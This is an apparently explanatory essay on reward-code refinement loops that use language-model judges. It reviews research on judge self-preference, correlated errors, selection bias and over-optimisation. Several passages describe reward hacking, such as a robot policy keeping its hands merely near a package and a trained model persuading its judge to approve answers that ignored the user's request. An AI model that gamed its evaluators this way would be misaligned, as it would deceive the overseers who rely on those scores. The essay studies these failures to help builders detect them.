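Writing reward code is more like writing a test than answering a question, and models can be much worse at writing tests than at judging individual answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well models judge single candidates with how well they write the standard candidates must meet. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises wrong inclusions and omissions. On programming tasks, models judged whether a program was correct with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90. But the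 test suites the same models wrote from the task descriptions accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the suites enforced requirements that weren't in the description.

This supports using a judge, because a model may recognise a good push that its own reward code fails to reward. But the gap disappeared, and even reversed, when the prompt stated an exact rule. Models asked to turn a rule such as "contains a double letter" into code scored an F1 of about 0.99, higher than when they judged individual words themselves. Letting the model reason first also helped. On one word-list task, it reduced GPT-5.1's gap from 0.26 to 0.01, though it didn't improve GPT-5.1's test suites. So the generator may need little help with a requirement like "within 10 centimetres of the mark", and the judge is most useful for the parts of the objective that are hard to express in code.

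However, better judgement doesn't always lead to better writing. Chen and colleagues also had models sample candidates and filter them with their own judgements, and the resulting sets were no better than those the models wrote in one attempt. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a second model that knew the correct answer explained a solver's mistakes to it, but solvers consistently failed to make full use of the feedback. So even when the judge diagnoses a fault correctly, the next version of the reward code can still contain it.

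None of these studies used robot trajectories, and almost all their problems had known answers. The studies suggest that a judge will help most with requirements it can check step by step from the record, and least with those that depend on taste or on the meaning of an ambiguous phrase. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models produced the new answers but, when asked to verify answers, often accepted both the new and the old ones. A judge that was equally permissive about an ambiguous phrase such as "hands on the package" might accept either contact or closeness, and so pass whichever one the generator had implemented.

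### Questions for the builder

A loop's result is only as reliable as five assumptions, which a builder can check before paying for the training runs.

1. Is the stated objective complete? Asking a model to look for gaps is a weak test. Chen and colleagues, in the study of written standards, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, and models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After allowing for false alarms, their ability to detect omissions was barely distinguishable from zero. A reviewer can challenge an item on the page, but has to think of a missing one unprompted. It is probably more productive for the designer to imagine a few behaviours that satisfy the text and would still be unwelcome, such as the ram, and add whatever sentence rules them out.

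2. Does the record contain the evidence that decides each requirement? For every clause of the objective, the builder should be able to name the measurement or image that would show a violation. "Undamaged" has none in the package simulator. Timing matters too. Package episodes last up to 500 steps, so if the 20 images that Lee and colleagues' judge receives are evenly spaced, they are about 25 steps apart, and a quick kick could fall between two of them.

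3. Do the sampled episodes include the rare failures? If a policy crushes the package in one episode out of ten, three episodes, the number Lee and colleagues' judge sees for each policy, will all look fine 73% of the time (0.9³). It takes 29 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure once, and about 300 if it happens in one episode out of a hundred. More episodes help only if the conditions vary enough. In the package simulator, the package always starts in the same place and only the destination changes, by up to half a metre in each direction. No number of episodes would show how the robot copes with a package that starts somewhere else.

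4. Can the judge tell these particular behaviours apart? Its accuracy on easy pairs says little about this, as Yu found when a judge that was excellent at comparing landings had to compare crashes from descriptions without velocities. Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. The stronger of Yu's two judges gave the same ranking of a pair in both presentation orders 87% of the time, against 74% for the weaker one, but was only 1.4 points more accurate. The builder needs some pairs with known answers, taken from the stage of training at which the loop will use the judge.

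5. Does the judge err independently of the generator? The builder can at least list what the two have in common: the model or model family, the environment description, the subtasks, and any reward code in the judge's prompt. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, so a judge from another family is a sensible choice. It doesn't guarantee independence, because two different models can misread the same vague sentence in the same way, and repeating the loop won't expose a mistake that both of them make.

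## How a blind spot shared by generator and judge survives refinement

A blind spot is a kind of fault that a model systematically fails to notice. When the generator and the judge share one, the generator writes the fault into the reward code, the judge approves the resulting behaviour, and nothing prompts the fault's removal in later rounds. Using a different model as the judge, which is the usual advice, works for some shared blind spots but not others, because at least four separate causes can lead to the same wrong approval.

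### Four causes of a wrong approval

The most obvious cause is that both models misread the objective in the same way. For example, both may take "hands on the package" to include hands hovering near it. A different model is worth trying because it may read the phrase correctly, but it may also make the same mistake. Rewriting the phrase as "both palms pressing on the package" is a better fix.

Both models may also fully understand the objective but lack the evidence to apply it. If the designer adds that the package must arrive undamaged, the judge may still pass the two-handed ram, because Lee and colleagues' simulator doesn't record damage and the video presumably shows an intact box. Changing the model wouldn't help, and a person watching the same video would probably pass the ram too.

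Another cause is self-preference, where the judge favours output that resembles its own. Suppose the judge receives the reward code along with the trajectory, and the code has a term called "hand contact" with a comment explaining why ten centimetres is close enough. A judge that would have written the same comment may accept its reasoning. Using a different model as the judge usually reduces this problem, though models with similar training can have similar preferences. Hiding the code is simpler, because the judge then sees only the agent's movements and no text written by a language model.

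The last cause is selection, which doesn't require the generator and judge to have anything in common. Every judge overrates some behaviours. One might slightly overrate smooth motion, and so prefer a robot that glides the package along with its chest to one that pushes hesitantly with both hands. When a loop trains eight policies and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to keep whatever the judge overrates. With a different judge, the loop selects for the behaviours that judge overrates instead.

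### What a missed flaw does to the results

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the generator writes 100 candidate reward functions, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed, and the judge accepts 95% of the sound ones. The table compares a judge that misses 10% of the flawed ones with one that misses 70%.

| | Misses 10% of flaws | Misses 70% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rewards accepted | 76 | 76 |
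| Flawed rewards accepted | 2 | 14 |
| All rewards accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Flawed share of accepted rewards | 2.6% | 15.6% |

The worse judge looks better in the logs because it accepts more candidates. Its verdicts are right 82% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would be right 80% of the time.

Refinement then improves the rewards but leaves the flaws that the judge misses. The worse judge rejects ten candidates, four sound and six flawed. Suppose the generator revises them until all ten are sound and the judge accepts them. The acceptance rate rises from 90% to 100%, and the share of sound rewards rises from 80% to 86%. The other 14 rewards are still flawed, but the judge accepts them and so gives the generator no feedback for fixing them.

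### Why more votes don't help much

A builder might hope to catch the remaining flaws by asking the judge several times. Whether this works depends on the kind of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise changes from one call to the next, so averaging reduces it. Bias stays the same, so averaging leaves it alone.

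Suppose a judge misses each flaw with a probability of 10%, independently on every call. A majority of three misses a flaw only if at least two calls miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Three votes cut the miss rate from 10% to 2.8%, which is well worth the extra calls.

Suppose that two thirds of flaws are always invisible to the judge, and that it misses each of the others 10% of the time. With one call, the miss rate is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.1, or 70%, the same as for the worse judge above. With a majority vote of three calls, it is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.028, or 67.6%. Of the 20 flawed rewards, about 13.5 get through instead of 14, and more votes can't bring that below 13.3.

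Requiring all three calls to approve doesn't help either. If the judge's mistakes about sound rewards are independent, about 68.6 of the 80 sound rewards get unanimous approval, along with 13.3 of the flawed ones. Flawed rewards then make up 16.3% of those approved, slightly more than after a single vote, because the stricter rule rejects more sound rewards and hardly any more flawed ones. Unanimous approval would probably still make the designer more confident.

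Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to measure how much a panel's votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of votes and φ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. With φ = 0, three votes count as three. In the invented example, the correlation between two calls on flawed rewards is about 0.86, so three votes are worth about 1.1 and no number of votes is worth as much as 1.2.

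Different models should make less similar errors than repeated calls to one model, but the nine models in Kohli's panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided about as much as 3.5. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and a panel of independent judges. A mixed panel can still catch a misreading that only some of its members make, but it can't supply evidence that none of them received.

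### Selection finds what the judge overrates

In the invented example, 13.3% of candidates carry an invisible flaw. The chance that at least one of n candidates has such a flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.133)ⁿ,

which is 68% for the eight candidates that Lee and colleagues' system trains per round on humanoid tasks, and about 90% for Eureka's 16.

A flawed candidate does harm only if it wins. If the flaw doesn't affect the judge's score, the candidate wins about as often as any other acceptable one, or in roughly 14% of rounds. But a flaw the judge can't see can also make the parts it can see easier. A robot that only has to keep its hands near the package can push it faster and straighter than one that has to maintain contact. If the flawed candidate always scores highest as a result, it wins whenever one appears, in 68% of rounds with eight candidates and 90% with 16. Training more candidates, which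 normally improves the result, then makes a wrong result more likely.

Selection also inflates scores when the judge has no blind spot and its errors are pure noise. Statisticians call this the winner's curse: the highest of several noisy scores usually belongs to a candidate that was partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let s be the spread of true quality among candidates, e the spread of the measurement noise, and σ = √(s² + e²). On average, the winner's score is too high by

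(1 − s²/σ²) × σ × κ,

where κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16.

Suppose true alignment varies between candidates by 0.05 and the judge's noise is 0.10. With four candidates, the winner appears to be 0.115 better than average, but only 0.023 of that is real. With 16, it appears to be 0.198 better, of which 0.040 is real. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the designer overestimates its quality by more.

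Hu and Tang tested this in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse. When the loop chose between rewrites using 16 test questions, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on questions it hadn't used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These questions had known answers, so the inflation didn't come from judge error.

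By this standard, the three episodes per policy that Lee and colleagues' judge sees are a very small sample, and code from the second round can beat better code from the fourth because of a lucky score. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. New episodes would do much the same for a reward loop, but if the same judge scores them, they correct only the errors due to luck, and the judge would still give the hovering hands full marks.

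### When more optimisation makes things worse

When a score's errors are pure noise, choosing the highest score still improves the true result on average, but by less than it appears to. Over-optimisation is worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward, the score the system optimises, strictly decreases the true reward.

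The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Reward models are neural networks that predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then used best-of-n selection, generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one that a small model scored highest, and checked that answer with the large model.

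As n increased, the true score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally produce, and log is the natural logarithm. α reflects how much real improvement the evaluator's scores bring at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that improvement. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

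The next table applies the formula to two invented evaluators, both with α = 1.

| Candidates | d | True score, β = 0.25 | True score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

With the better evaluator, a loop could train well over a hundred candidates before the results got worse. With the weaker one, results peak at about six candidates, and choosing from 148 is no better than taking the first answer. A builder can't estimate α and β from the judge's own scores, which generally keep rising after the results peak. Both values may be very different for reward functions, since each candidate goes through a training run that can exploit its faults.

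Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A judge of robot videos could similarly misjudge a strange posture that few people have filmed.

They also calculate that, under their assumptions, training in k stages, with a new reward model fitted to new labels at each stage, raises the true score by a further βd log k, where β comes from their formula for reinforcement learning. But the new labels have to come from the true standard. A refinement loop that asks the same judge in every round gains no new information about what the designer wants, however many rounds it runs.

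They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't account for the possibility that the labels don't match what people want. As an example, they cite a robotic hand from Christiano and colleagues' work that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because people judged it by appearance.

### Training against model judges

Recent experiments show the same rise and fall when the evaluator is a language model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer against a fixed list of criteria. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a separate set of answers every 20 training steps. GPT-4o-mini also scored that set, so the two judges' scores are comparable.

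On the medical questions, the scores from both judges rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On the science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Claude may make errors too, but a constant bias in either judge wouldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

Yang and colleagues got better results by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut was rewarded every time. With half the criteria removed, Claude's average score late in the science training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, though it still fell 16.4 points from its peak. A reward loop could drop subtasks in the same way. This would make taking a shortcut on one subtask less rewarding, but it wouldn't help if no subtask tests for contact.

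Using a larger judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges of several sizes to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models against them. When the judges scored without reasoning first, gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the trained models eventually fell at every judge size, although with larger judges they peaked higher and fell later.

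Liu and colleagues read answers from a model trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring. In more than 100 examples, the model consistently failed to do what the user asked and wrote text that persuaded the judge to approve anyway. Judges of this kind had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b's ratings kept rising. GPT-4.1, the judge on an unrelated benchmark, chose this model's creative writing over a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

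This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a second model for the final check. It is limited because only one of the three models they trained did this well on the benchmark, and because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, although both of Lee and colleagues' judges do too. The same trick wouldn't work in a video, since a robot can't write persuasive text, but misleading names or comments in reward code might have a similar effect on a judge that reads the code.

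The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers also did not predict the outcome. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the best reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the models trained against them behaved very differently.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), training first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced the flaw and how often the judge accepted it. This held in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, all of which used hard problems. A rare flaw that the judge always accepts may therefore matter less than a common one that it usually accepts. When one model writes the reward code and judges the result, both rates can be high for the same flaw. Lyu and colleagues planted the flaws in the models beforehand, so the rule is less certain for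 flaws that arise naturally.

### Refining without training

A loop can also exploit a judge without changing any model's weights, by rewriting a text and keeping the versions that score well. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), an early study, had one model write essays and, under a different prompt, grade them and suggest improvements. People graded the essays by the same criteria, and a significant divergence between the two sets of scores counted as reward hacking.

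*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this happening in commercial systems that rewrote prompts for contract review and similar work. In one case, the optimiser found wording that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects. In another, a data error had marked a correct finding as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the rules that produced that finding. Wahi concludes that such loops move towards a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. This is one engineer's field report, with small test sets and single runs, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how common they are.

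The problem also arises without a model judge. *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, includes an earlier study in which agents repeatedly optimised code against an easily computed performance measure. On two benchmarks, 73.8% and 46.8% of the optimisations improved that measure without improving performance on the real task.

Old mistakes can also persist because the generator sees them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas a majority vote over fresh solutions improved steadily as more were added. Most reward loops give the generator the previous best code, so it may copy a faulty contact term into every new version even if it would have written a better one from scratch. Starting one or two candidates per round without the old code would be a simple precaution, though it wouldn't help with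 a misreading that the generator repeats even when it starts fresh.

The judge's comments may not point to the serious faults either. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), no judge's critiques consistently helped across tasks. The critiques focused too much on style, and judges gave some answers with real mistakes high scores because they were easy to follow.

Judged refinement can work. Without a judge, the answers in *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) became longer and eventually worse, and in one example the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Adding a judge that could reject a revision or stop the process prevented this. The vision-language judge in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) learned from its own output, and tests on outside benchmarks showed that it still improved over four rounds, though unevenly across subjects.

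The choice of judge can determine whether refinement seems to improve outputs at all. *STRIVE* (2026) compared single attempts with refined ones from the same commercial generators on a plausibility-writing task. Refinement raised the share of top-rated outputs from 28.3% to 74.8% when a GPT model was the judge, but lowered it from 51.7% to 48.7% when a Qwen model was. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell which result is closer to the truth, and a builder who had used only one judge would have had no reason to doubt its ratings.

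### Signs in the logs

A builder can look for several warning signs before anyone watches a video:

- The judge's score rises while another measure stays flat or falls. Wahi's system raises a warning when the pass rate improves on the cases used for optimisation but not on held-out ones. In a reward loop, the other measure could be a success flag.
- Disagreements between two judges mostly go one way. GPT-4o-mini often credited Yang and colleagues' models with meeting criteria that Claude said they had missed, but the reverse happened at most 3.1% of the time.
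- Candidates become more alike. Late in Yang and colleagues' training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and lists, and on the science questions every answer ran to the length limit. The equivalent for robots might be eight policies with the same odd posture, or episodes that always last until time runs out.
- The score jumps after a long period of slow progress. This happened to Liu and colleagues after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, probably when the models discovered what persuaded the judge.
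- The winning policy scores noticeably lower on new episodes, which suggests that it won partly by luck.
- Default values appear among the verdicts. Wahi's software replaced unreadable verdicts with a middling score, which happened to be closer to the human average, so the system promoted a prompt that had broken the judge.
- One requirement gets full marks from the first round onwards, whatever the candidate. It may be easy, or the judge may be unable to recognise a violation.

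A shared misreading is likely to produce only the last sign on the list, and the log would show the same thing if every robot really had kept its hands on the package. A second measure helps only if it doesn't have the same blind spot. With Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, the training score and the check rose together, and people found the problem only when they read the answers.

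## Measured evidence that models share errors and favour their own output

A judge's approval is weak evidence if the judge shares the generator's blind spots. Researchers have tested whether judges favour their own output and whether different models make the same mistakes. Nearly all of this work used text, not robots. It suggests that self-preference varies a lot between models and is easy to overestimate, while shared mistakes are common even between models from different companies.

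### When a preference is not yet a bias

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models can recognise their own text and tend to favour it, and that the models best at recognising it favoured it most. The simplest way to measure this preference is to count how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's, but a high count doesn't necessarily show bias, because a judge that writes better answers ought to pick them more often.

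Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the problem as

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b),

where δ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, b is the judge's bias, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does with a lead in reward. An unbiased judge whose answers are one point better (δ = 1, b = 0) picks them 73% of the time. A biased judge whose answers are no better (δ = 0, b = 1) also picks them 73% of the time.

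To separate the two cases, they subtract the rate at which an unbiased judge would pick the same answers, which gives a score of 73 − 73 = 0 points for the unbiased judge and 73 − 50 = 23 for the biased one. Nobody has an unbiased judge, so they use the pooled verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 instead.

This correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seems to favour itself slightly. But the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen was underrating them.

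Larger models had much lower scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points, while the 14B version scored 2.1. However, a small model could score high without preferring its own answers. If the panel picks a small model's answers 8% of the time because they are usually worse, a judge that chooses at random picks them 50% of the time and scores 42 points. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) later attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

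Scores of two or three points are also hard to interpret, because the panel makes mistakes too. When people labelled 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the panel on 74. The panel gave the stronger model a win rate of 66%, and people gave it 63%.

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version, so style seems to account for a good part of the effect. Training two models on the same data also reduced the bias in both, but this is a poor remedy for a refinement loop because it could give the generator and judge more mistakes in common.

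### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally rated answers from other models, seeing each pair once in each order.

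The first column of the table gives the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer in both orders. The baseline is the same share for a pre-designated answer in pairs where neither answer was the model's own. An unbiased judge's expected share is at most 50%, because a pair counts only if the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. The last column gives the model's accuracy on pairs with a large gap in quality.

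| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 | 51% |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Skill at judging didn't predict fairness. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate model on easy pairs but also the most biased towards itself. A measured bias near zero doesn't prove that a model is fair. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped, so the test had little chance of detecting a preference.

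The method depends on the two scoring models, whose scores for the same answer differed by more than half a point 28% of the time. With scores this noisy, an answer from a generally strong model is probably a little better than a rival answer with the same score, so some of the apparent self-preference may reflect real differences in quality. This can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose against its own answers, which scored well.

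Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by asking the judge for five separate choices, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority. Across the four highly biased models they tested, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average for the other three must have been only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

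A related problem is preference leakage, in which a judge favours output from models related to it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate preference leakage from a judge's preference for its own output. A builder who replaces the judge with a model related to the generator may therefore keep some of the bias.

### The effect of a label

Style gives a judge a clue to who wrote an answer. To remove that clue, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose story elements instead of writing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 elements from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

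All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing its source. Seven gave their own selections a higher average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

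Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. In a version of the analysis that allowed each judge its own bias, the biases varied considerably, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points depending on the criterion. This is consistent with the equal-quality experiment, where strong biases in opposite directions would also largely cancel out. An average over ten models isn't much help to a builder who needs to know about one particular judge.

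Chae and colleagues then told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges showed this effect. The "own" label also raised scores for research proposals, although it slightly lowered their feasibility scores.

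A refinement loop can supply this label by accident. If the judge's prompt describes the reward as "the code you wrote", or if the model writes and judges in the same conversation, it has been told that it is assessing its own work. A simple fix is to run the judge in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the code.

When one generator writes all the candidates, a fixed bonus for that generator's work doesn't change which candidate wins, but it can push a score past a stopping threshold. On a scale from 1 to 7, a bonus of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range, so a policy that should score 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 could pass a threshold of 0.80. The bonus would also distort a comparison between the generator's reward and one written by a person.

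### Wrong in the same way

A judge with no self-preference can still approve a bad reward if it would have made the same mistake as the generator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

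These rates apply only when both models are wrong, so they don't give the share of a generator's mistakes that a judge would approve. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it shares 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the generator's mistakes. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, because a wrong option can mislead people and models alike, and answer keys sometimes contain errors.

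On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often, other things being equal. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 points more often than two average models. Company and architecture mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing both added 14.2 points and the same difference in accuracy added 5.0. Picking two of the best available models from different companies therefore makes their errors somewhat more independent, but their high accuracy may undo part of that benefit.

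Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

### Similar models give each other higher marks

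Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they would agree by chance on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.54. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow choice counts for less than a confident one.

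They then asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from other models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also controlled for accuracy, because better models may both resemble the judge more and deserve higher marks. The correlation fell but was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

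In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and greatly overestimated the accuracy of both. The two formats aren't perfectly comparable, but the 30-point gap for the small Qwen model is too large to dismiss.

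Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but newer work shows the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors were more strongly correlated among accurate frontier judges than among the main panel of ten judges, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of its comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

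### Unanimous and wrong

A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so the panel was wrong on 15% of these items. Independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

Judges also answered too often that one text contradicted another. This error made up 51% of the confusions on items that every judge got wrong. A builder can correct for a bias like this, but needs some labelled examples to find it.

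*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested whether a conclusion is more likely to be correct when judges from two providers both reach it. Across 23 comparisons between systems, requiring agreement raised the share of correct conclusions from about 80% to 90%. However, most of the benefit came from filtering out one poor judge. Two of the better judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, were each right on 22 comparisons and wrong on the same one, so requiring them to agree did not improve accuracy. Without human judgements, a user couldn't have told whether requiring agreement was filtering out a poor judge or making no difference.

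The same work cites a result from Arena Team (2026) in which twelve judges agreed unanimously but matched the human vote on only 60.6% of comparisons. A unanimous panel can therefore be a poor predictor of what an individual user prefers. The judges were not necessarily wrong on the other 39.4%, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

The stated criteria may cause some of the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Possible explanations include similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, and unwritten conventions that human raters followed. The data don't distinguish between these causes, so they don't show whether a different judge or a better stated objective would have helped.

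There is also weak evidence that model judges can agree with a model's description of itself when people don't. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. People and three model judges then rated samples of the models' writing. For "responsiveness", roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's.

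If this pattern holds up, a generator's explanation of what its reward code achieves and a judge's assessment of the result could agree with each other but not with what people see. However, the pattern appeared for only one of five traits, and its p-value of 0.04 was not corrected for multiple tests. Contreras calls it suggestive. People and judges also agreed fairly well on responsiveness, with a correlation of 0.59.

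### How often trajectory judges agree with people

Judging agents that operate computers, whose trajectories consist of screenshots and actions, tests a model's judgement of behaviour more directly than judging text answers does. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of judging whether such agents had completed their tasks, using 500 runs. ZeroGUI takes a vote among model verdicts. In WebJudge, one model lists the milestones the task requires, another describes what changed between each pair of screenshots, and a third uses both to decide whether the agent succeeded.

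WebJudge agreed with human experts on 90.0% of the runs, but its F1 score was only about 77%. The two figures differ because most runs were failures. F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of successes the judge accepted, FP the number of failures it accepted and FN the number of successes it rejected. Correctly rejected failures count towards agreement but don't appear in this formula.

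The counts behind the figures aren't published, but most can be calculated. WebJudge made 50 errors in 500 runs. Its reported F1 of 77.27% requires 85 correct acceptances, because 170 / (170 + 50) = 0.7727. (The paper's text gives 77.42%, which no whole number of acceptances would produce.) The other 365 correct verdicts were rejections. The same calculation for ZeroGUI gives 116 correct acceptances and 117 errors.

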